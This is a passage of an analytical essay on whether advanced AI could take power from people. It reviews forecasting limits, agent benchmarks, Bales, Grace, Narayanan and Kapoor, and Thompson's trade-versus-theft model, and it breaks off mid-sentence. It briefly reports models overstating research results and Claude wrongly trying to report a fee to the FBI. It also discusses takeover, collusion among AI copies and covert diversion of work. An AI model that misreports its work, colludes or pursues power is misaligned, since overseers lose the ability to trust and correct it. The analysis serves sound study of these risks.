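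Their argument depends on what counts as a short-term goal. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a design for a bridge. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until somebody has carried it out. An AI with only short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

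According to Barak and Edelman, people lose control only if two hypotheses are true:

1. Some powerful AI will have long-term goals.
2. In several key fields, only AI with long-term goals will be powerful.

The second matters because a hostile AI would have to overpower the people of its own time, who will have short-term AI to help them. If short-term AI is almost as useful as long-term AI, a country that uses only short-term AI will not be at a serious disadvantage.

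Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs all of the other. An AI adviser can explain its suggestions in terms people understand, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves could justify, like a queen sacrifice in chess. The board would have to follow it blindly, perhaps for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do this, and they also doubt that such strategies work outside games.

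Their main reason is that processing more information helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. Sophisticated forecasters beat simple rules of thumb by a wide margin over short periods, but the future eventually becomes so uncertain that everyone does about as well as the rule of thumb. They think this also explains why companies and countries do not choose leaders purely for intelligence.

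Reinforcement learning also becomes harder as tasks get longer. Suppose a system gets a reward only after *H* actions, and each action has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *q*)<sup>H</sup>. If *q* is 1 percent, the system reaches it about once in 3 attempts when the task takes 100 actions, once in 23,000 when it takes 1,000, and once in more than 500 million when it takes 2,000. Failed attempts provide almost nothing to learn from. And a company, unlike a game program, can't start again after a failed product launch.

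Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful AI on short-term objectives, which gives a system little reason to form long-term goals. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low reward, and collect easy rewards later. But training that rewards each task separately never favours that sacrifice. This part of the argument concerns the independence premise, and it weakens as developers reward longer sequences of work.

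They also argued that people might extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so an AI planner could often explain its plan to a less able judge. Such explanations would not be possible for the strategies in the chief-executive example, if any exist, because those strategies have no short explanation.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

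Barak and Edelman's own example of a limited horizon is the weather, where scientists can measure both the benefit of better methods and the limit on them. The limit exists because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its present state grow into large ones. If a forecast starts with an error *e* that doubles every *T* days, it becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, after

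*t* = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*) days.

When *T* is a day and a half, measurements ten times more accurate extend the forecast by 1.5 × 3.3, or about 5 days. Another tenfold improvement adds only 5 more. Using detailed simulations, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) similarly found in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that a tenfold cut in the starting error would add as much as 5 days, and they put the overall limit at around two weeks. The limit exists because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones, so each further improvement adds less time. The formula leaves this out, so it would allow a forecast of any length, given good enough measurements.

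Machine learning has brought large gains within that limit. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a DeepMind model trained on 39 years of weather records. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine, where the conventional method needs a supercomputer. Its errors on one standard measure of the pressure pattern were roughly 7 to 14 percent smaller. By the formula, that adds about four to eight hours to the forecast, or somewhat more towards the end, when errors grow more slowly, but still less than a day.

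The exact limit is still in dispute. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions using data on the weather that followed, and the resulting forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Real forecasters don't have that data in advance, but the result suggests that better starting data might improve forecasts further ahead than scientists had thought. But Selz and Craig (2023) found that a similar machine-learning model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such a model could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

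The weather is an imperfect guide to politics because rivals, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts, which makes long-range political prediction harder. But a strategist can also influence what happens. A government that controls a port, for example, doesn't need to predict whether the port will stay open to its ships. Even with the weather, some long-range predictions are easy, such as that London will be warmer in July than in January, and a strategist can rely on predictions of that kind.

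### Replies to the argument

A small advantage can become large if the planner uses it often. Suppose that an AI has a 51 percent chance of winning each contest with a rival, and that the contests are independent and equally important. It has about a 73 percent chance of winning more than half of 1,000 contests, and about a 98 percent chance of winning more than half of 10,000. Compounding also enlarges small advantages. Money that earns 10 percent a year for 50 years ends up two and a half times as large as the same sum at 8 percent. This argument works best for trading, hacking and advertising, which provide thousands of separate chances. It works less well for wars and coups, because they are few and one defeat can rule out further attempts.

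A planner can also react to events instead of predicting them. A thermostat keeps a house warm without a weather forecast because it measures the temperature and corrects errors before they grow. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but a planner who can check conditions every minute and change course doesn't need to predict nearly as far. This gives a fast AI planner an advantage over a human chief executive who must approve each decision of an AI adviser. The human could let the adviser act alone, but would then give up some of the control that Barak and Edelman's comparison assumes.

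AI may also be able to gain power through many short tasks. Barak and Edelman gave examples of what a takeover might require, such as founding companies, running political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. Each can be broken down into work that short-term AI may do very well. If that is enough, people wouldn't be safe just because AI wasn't brilliant at strategy. But Barak and Edelman's point is that people could use short-term AI for the same tasks. The outcome would then depend on who had more AI labour and whether it was loyal.

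In a further objection beneath the essay, one reader wrote that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that beats people, so the essay would have to rule out all of them. That is a fair criticism of the confident title, but Barak and Edelman claimed only that such an advantage was unlikely. Another reader denied that scientists pursue short-term goals, citing Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, whose value was uncertain until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. A proof is easy to judge once it exists, but someone has to choose a direction years earlier. Tests of AI therefore need to cover that choice as well as the finished product.

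### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects to complete from start to finish. Its 240 projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Most came from freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest had taken over 100 hours.

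Trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. They agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

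A rise from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months is very fast, and the projects cover far more kinds of work than software. But a client can judge all of them on delivery, so they are short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involved dealing with other people or whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. A political campaign or a business strategy would be excluded on both grounds. The index therefore strongly supports the expectation that short-term AI will become powerful, but it provides almost no evidence about long-range planning.

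### The length of task that agents can complete

The best-known measure of progress on longer work is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>k</sup>)

Here *p* is the model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time *t*, *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

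When METR introduced the measure, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

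| Model | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

A year's work is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings above 16 hours. If the horizon passed 16 hours in spring 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach a year's work in autumn 2028.

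That extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. The horizon may also exaggerate some past gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Much of the tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 lay in this range, so it was easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

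A 50 percent chance of success is also too low for many purposes. If *k* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time at 4-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only at tasks of about 10 minutes. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. An agent that notices its mistakes can try again, so low reliability matters less when retrying is easy. But it is a serious problem for a secret plan, which the first visible mistake might expose.

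METR's definition of a task is also relevant to the reply about short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a team could split them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Running many copies of an AI helps greatly with work that can be split up, but much less with long tasks of this kind.

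### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, capabilities on some tasks kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

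Companies' internal records show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

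Naam uses such records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR timed people who were new to each task, and a specialist inside a company might finish the same work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a factor of three or four, probably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

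Naam also thinks the gap is growing. But OpenAI's figures show steady improvement. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose 2.7-fold in seven months, so messy work slows agents down but has not stopped their progress.

### AI in charge of a shop

Running a business is closer to the job of Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive, because early decisions affect later ones and profit takes time to appear. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock from suppliers by email and set prices. A full run used more than 20 million tokens.

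The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. But every model failed in some runs, and Claude lost money in its worst one. Models misread delivery dates, for example, and never recovered. In one run, Claude treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The failures did not cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so forgetting does not adequately explain them.

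Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a harder version of the test, which simulates a year, with about $8,000. Andon Labs, which makes the test, estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

Real customers were harder to deal with than simulated ones. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop lost money. In a second phase, newer models and better tools mostly ended the losses, although staff could still talk Claude into bad deals.

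These experiments show that agents can pursue a goal over a long series of decisions, which many early agents couldn't do reliably. They don't test the comparison Barak and Edelman care about, which would require a firm run by AI to compete for several years against a firm with a human leader and equally good AI staff. A vending machine also has few competitors and no adversaries, and experimenters can restart the simulation after a bankruptcy.

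### AI that does AI research

AI research is another test of long-range work. A researcher has to choose a promising question, abandon failed ideas and decide when a result is real. If AI could do this well, it would also strengthen the compute premise, since AI that improved its own algorithms would get more ability from the same chips.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI describes an October 2026 test that asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had devised and the models had not seen. Using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated their results, a serious fault in work that others can't check quickly. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability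 to invent.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents received the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. Still, the agents were strong in engineering and weak in research judgement, which fits what METR and OpenAI found.

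Another way to measure how long AI's advantage lasts is by the money spent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people make equal progress. AI is better value than people only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1 percent improvement. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by only 1 to 1.5 percent on budgets of up to $10,000. This is the pattern of diminishing returns that Barak and Edelman predicted, though the human costs are very uncertain and stronger models have since appeared.

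AI can speed up research considerably without doing all of it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot with one well-defined task, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model alone accounted for this 1.8-fold speed-up.

It is harder to establish whether such help has accelerated AI progress as a whole. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.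 Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. FutureSearch notes that, according to the company's documentation, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

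However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if each advance is harder than the last and AI is doing a lot of the work needed to keep progress steady. The situation could also have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely than the report did. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

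### Which expectations have held

Barak and Edelman were right that AI would become powerful first where people can evaluate a finished piece of work. Agents now complete many freelance projects and software tasks that take a person a day, but they still choose research directions badly and make costly mistakes in business. Barak and Edelman were also right to expect that AI would be useful without being superhuman at strategy. Their scepticism about AI's ability to manipulate people now looks less justified, since AI has beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations.

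In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings, a view that is now out of date. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses OpenAI figures showing that, after the first stage of training, GPT-5.2 predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The models' large gains in ability over that period therefore came almost entirely from reasoning before answering and from later training, in which reinforcement learning plays a major part.

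The formula for the weakening signal was correct, but Barak and Edelman underestimated how far developers could reduce *q*. A model that has learned to write code from human text makes far fewer fatal mistakes than one that starts from nothing. If *q* falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of completing 1,000 actions rises from one in 23,000 to more than one in three. Developers can also reward intermediate steps and reset a software project to an earlier state, just as a chess program resets the board.

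Nobody can reset a real company or government in this way, but developers can build simulated firms and rivals for AI to practise on, as the vending-machine tests already do on a small scale. How much this practice would improve long-range planning depends on whether strategies that work on simulated people also work on real ones.

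## Philosophical and economic analysis of how ability becomes power

An AI that could plan a ten-year campaign better than any person would still have to get people to obey it or manage without them. The conversion premise covers this step. Philosophers have examined the premise by asking what "power" means in the argument, and an economist by asking when a very powerful AI would gain more from theft than from trade.

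### Two meanings of power

A short argument for the conversion premise runs as follows:

1. Whenever somebody gains power, somebody else loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others will lose power, probably including humans.

Bales shows that "power" means different things in steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is true if "power" means domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but false if it means power-to. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, but the patients can also do more. Step 2 is about power-to, because the usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern resources and abilities that help with almost any goal. If "power" means domination in both steps, step 2 still needs an argument.

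### Instrumental convergence

The usual support for step 2 is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals would adopt many of the same instrumental goals, which are useful steps toward a final goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists four: staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's own thinking and keeping one's final goal unchanged. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that cures diseases both need electricity, and neither can finish its work if it is switched off.

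This primarily supports a claim about power-to, the ability to achieve goals. Money and chips let an AI achieve more, whatever its goals. The thesis implies that an AI would seek power over people only if controlling them is a good way to get or keep such resources. It might be, since people own the power stations and can turn the AI off.

Power can also be useful for a goal without being worth the effort of getting it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), by the researcher Katja Grace, points out that controlling the universe would help a person find romance, but nobody looking for romance tries to do it, because it would take far too much effort. Whether a takeover would be worthwhile for an AI depends on quantities that the thesis leaves out.

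Suppose that an AI can achieve a share *v* of its goal peacefully, that a successful takeover would achieve all of it, and that people would switch the AI off after a failed takeover, so it would achieve nothing. The AI gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than *v*. It would need a chance above 95 percent if peaceful methods achieve 95 percent of the goal, but a 2 percent chance would be enough if they achieve 1 percent.

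Broadly scoped goals, as Bales calls them, make *v* small. These goals cover long periods and large scales, and more is always better. An AI that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has such a goal. An AI that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute has a narrow goal, which it can achieve almost fully without controlling anybody. But Bales notes that if seizing control were easy enough, even systems with narrow goals might agree to do it together and share the benefits.

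The calculation also assumes that the AI is a utility maximiser, an agent that always picks whatever best serves a fixed measure of value. Grace doubts that developers will build many AIs like that. The calculations are too hard for any physical system to be a perfect maximiser, so real systems lie on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by commissioning research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire would be near the other. Grace expects customers to prefer systems well short of that extreme, because a system that looks for strange new ways to reach its goal causes trouble for its owner long before it threatens the world.

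Grace acknowledges an opposing incentive, since an AI that works out its own strategy saves its owner that work. Developers have followed this incentive since 2022. But an agent can finish a long project by ordinary methods without being anything like a maximiser, so growing time horizons are not enough evidence for the independence premise.

### Three ways in which people could lose power

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment.

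| Form | What it means | When AI would be likely to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI has illegitimate power over people | When controlling people is useful to it and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | People lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friendship and meaning | When broadly scoped goals lead it to take most resources or suppress even minor interference |
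| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation | When its goals are broad enough for the course of civilisation to matter to them |

AI could gain power without making people worse off. An AI that became rich and hired people would direct their work, but those people might live better than before. If AI systems left the Earth to humanity and built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, people could still live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

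Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and where they play, but with their consent and for their benefit. It would be harder to defend an AI that controlled people for its own purposes on these grounds.

On one influential view, an AI would dominate people as soon as it could control them at will, even if it never did. Bales thinks such domination would plausibly follow if highly capable AI systems ran the armed forces and the economy and used that position to gain wealth and political power. It is harder to say whether they would exercise their control.

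### What the repaired arguments need

Bales repairs the short argument in two ways. In one version, AI would seek power over people because that power is useful to it. People can work for the AI, and if left free, they might shut it down or build a competitor.

This version of the argument works only if the AI's abilities fall within a range Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". An AI below that range is too weak to control people. One above it may do every job better than people can and have nothing to fear from them, in which case controlling them is a waste of effort. The zone might not exist, because any AI able to overpower humanity might already be too strong to need to. If it does exist and AI improves gradually, some systems will probably fall within it.

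An AI would also have reason to use force only if it gained more that way than by trading. Countries often buy from their neighbours what they could try to seize, because war is expensive and they might lose. An AI that used force would face retaliation from people with AI systems of their own. Those systems might be weaker than the attacker, but they would reduce its advantage, and people might ally with some powerful AI systems against others. Bales adds that trade can be a means of control, so peaceful trade would complicate the argument for disempowerment without ruling disempowerment out.

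In the other version, an AI could acquire and use power-to in ways that take resources people need or otherwise harm them, without controlling anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the extreme case, in which an AI uses even the atoms of people's bodies for something else. This version can hold no matter how strong the AI is, since it does not depend on the AI needing people's labour or having a reason to fear them. But it does require either an AI with goals so broad that it never has enough resources, or so many AIs with modest goals that together they use up what people need.

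Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks only what would follow. Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment would be relatively strong if AI systems were radically more capable than people and pursued power without limit, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagine. But Bales finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled. The analysis makes the conversion premise more precise but gives little reason to think it more or less likely.

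### Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they replace it with capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, they expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing part of most jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

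The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. On that definition, greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, but an AI's scores in mathematics are not enough to show that it is intelligent. If intelligence means something closer to skill at reasoning, the scores are relevant, but the link to power needs evidence.

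Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe their power more to technology and institutions than to their brains. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had objected that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna brought people anywhere near the highest possible level of ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he is treating ability as biological. They say modern people can predict elections because they have data, training and tools, including AI, and they never supposed that a savanna-dweller transported to the present could do the same.

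They also hold that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks, because the institutions involved are slow to change. Making an AI more capable does not by itself remove such an obstacle. For the same reason, they do not expect AI that improves its own design to become overwhelmingly powerful. Its effects depend on deployment, where companies, regulators and users can all intervene.

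*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that *AI as Normal Technology* moves from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies and people can control it. The first claim may be true without the second, since a change can take decades and still be unlike any before it. The longer version of *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to being right about the labour market in 2035.

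*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests one way AI may differ from earlier machines. When machines replaced human muscle, people moved to work that used their brains. If machines replace brains as well, it is unclear what people would move to. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would move to controlling the AI. But if people fell as far behind the AI as chess players did behind their programs, they would keep the legal authority to refuse its advice but have little practical control.

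Capability and power are distinct, so an AI takeover can't be inferred directly from benchmark scores. But this distinction doesn't show that capable AI systems won't gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, and they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. If people give AI systems control of bank accounts, weapons and factories, those limits will weaken even if the AI's design doesn't change.

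### Whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage

Grace's case against the conversion premise begins by comparing two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who may spend all day getting a pot of water. Bob is an average 21st-century American who can order drinks from overseas. Bob is less intelligent but far more powerful, because he has access to what billions of other people have discovered and built. So an AI only as clever as one person could do almost nothing on its own.

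An AI with access to modern society would do better, but Grace thinks people exaggerate by how much. Someone twice as clever as everyone else earns more money and buys a larger share of the same technology, rather than getting technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. We should not expect an entity somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo what a hundred thousand people achieved together.

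This is a good objection to stories about a single brilliant machine, but a weak one to stories about many copies. If the Manhattan Project took three years, it used about 300,000 worker-years. By the earlier calculation, a year of OpenAI's output at the 2025 rate equalled at least ten times that much labour. Most of the project's workers built and ran factories, which the models could not have done. Still, the quantity of AI labour is no longer the main obstacle. Grace herself wrote that AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over, and that the usual argument left out the empirical question of quantity.

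The objection still matters because somebody owns those copies. Grace expects AI systems to sell their work, with the proceeds going to their owners. An AI without wages, property or legal rights doesn't accumulate power by being productive, unless it secretly directs some of its work to its own ends. The power would belong to OpenAI or its customers until the independence premise also held.

Grace adds that intelligence is only one of many sources of power, alongside money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful but not decisive advantage. Grace rejects the objection that people are too similar for such comparisons to mean much, because human ability varies widely. In chess, for example, computers reached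 amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

That answer only partly addresses the reply. A person with an IQ of 130 still works at human speed, has one body and can't be copied, so we can infer little from earnings about an agent that differs from people in all these respects at once. The earnings data do show that extra intelligence has not been enough by itself.

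Lack of trust is another disadvantage for AI. An employer who can't tell what an AI values has reason to prefer a slightly less able person, or a simpler system, for any job in which betrayal would do serious harm. This protects people only while the difference in performance is small, because competition makes it expensive to turn down a much better worker.

Some tasks may also leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a good player at noughts and crosses, and a brilliant designer could do little to improve the fork. Little may change if both sides of a contest have equally good and loyal AI. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with the same verdicts as before.

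Finally, Grace applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. The argument seems to imply that they will destroy the world, yet most people think they can be kept under control. A defender of the argument could point out that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents and resign. Grace accepts that such differences may exist but says the argument must then include them. The difference here is that an illegal plan in a corporation usually requires many employees to stay silent, whereas an AI could carry out a plan with copies of itself. How much safety is lost depends on whether the copies would report one another.

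Grace thought AI systems would probably surpass people at absorbing information and co-ordinating, and guessed that most important tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. She considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but saw no good reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Thompson's model of trade and theft

Bales leaves open whether an AI would gain more by force than by trade. Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, studies that question in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. Thompson makes pessimistic assumptions about the AI. It gives no weight to human welfare, wants as many resources as it can get and, in all but the first case, is too strong for any government to punish. In the paper's example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and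 people own the zinc.

In the first case people can still punish theft, for example by cutting the AI's electricity or revoking its internet access. The AI chooses between trade and theft, and people then decide whether to punish. They will punish only if they lose less by doing so than by tolerating the theft. If they would lose 4 by tolerating a theft and 3 by punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI trades. If they would lose 6 by punishing it, they do nothing and the AI steals.

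Thompson's threat is either credible or not, but in practice people might also fail to notice a theft. Suppose that trade is worth 5 to the AI, an undetected theft 8 and a punished theft −10, and that people detect and punish theft with probability *p*. The average value of theft is

8(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 8 − 18*p*.

This equals 5 when *p* is one in six, so theft is no longer worthwhile if the chance of punishment is higher. Under these conditions, the AI would behave well even if it had no concern for people.

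The result depends heavily on how much the AI stands to gain. If an undetected theft is worth 800 instead of 8, and the other numbers stay the same, people have to catch more than 98 percent of thefts. Deterrence therefore works much better against an AI that might embezzle money than against one that might seize a country, especially because people can punish a machine only so severely, and shutting it down may be the worst they can do.

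In the second case, punishment no longer works, but there are rival AIs of equal strength, each with its own territory. People can move part of their zinc production from one territory to another. The local AI can steal everything, or it can "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets from taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period after people have moved, and *T* what it gets in each period by skimming. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. A patient AI has a δ close to 1. Skimming pays at least as well as theft if

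*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the discounted loss in each later period, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything. If *S* is 8, *T* is 7 and *s* is 6, skimming is at least as good as theft when δ is at least 0.5. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would get 70 from skimming forever and 62 from theft.

Competition between AIs protects people only if people can switch providers and the AIs do not collude. A company can transfer its money and data to another provider in days, but it cannot move a mine. The independence premise requires AIs to collude, so competition offers no protection if that premise is fully true.

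In the third case, there is a single AI and people cannot escape it. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator has an "encompassing interest" in the country's prosperity because a richer population yields more tax. If the AI takes everything this year, people have little reason to produce much next year. The same inequality applies, with *T* as the tax and *s* as the yield from a demoralised population. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might commit to a fixed tax so that people invest more.

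Thompson therefore warns against a safety proposal to give AI short-term preferences. Some researchers favor it because an AI that cares only about the near future has little reason to seize power for later use. Thompson replies that a short-sighted AI that already had power would plunder. Both points can be right. Short horizons reduce the motive for a takeover, as Bales's analysis also implies, but they would make the aftermath worse if a takeover happened anyway.

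In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. If people produce only enough for themselves, the AI's best way to get more is to pay in advance. It does this if β*E* ≥ *I*, where *E* is the value of trade, *I* is the value of leaving people alone and working on something else, and β discounts the delay before delivery. If *E* is 5 and *I* is 4, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapted this from research on traders and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

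People are in a weaker position than the result suggests. In the game, the AI can't threaten those who refuse to produce, though an AI strong enough to ignore every government presumably could. The game also treats humanity as one player, but billions of people would have to hold back production together, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires three conditions to hold at once:

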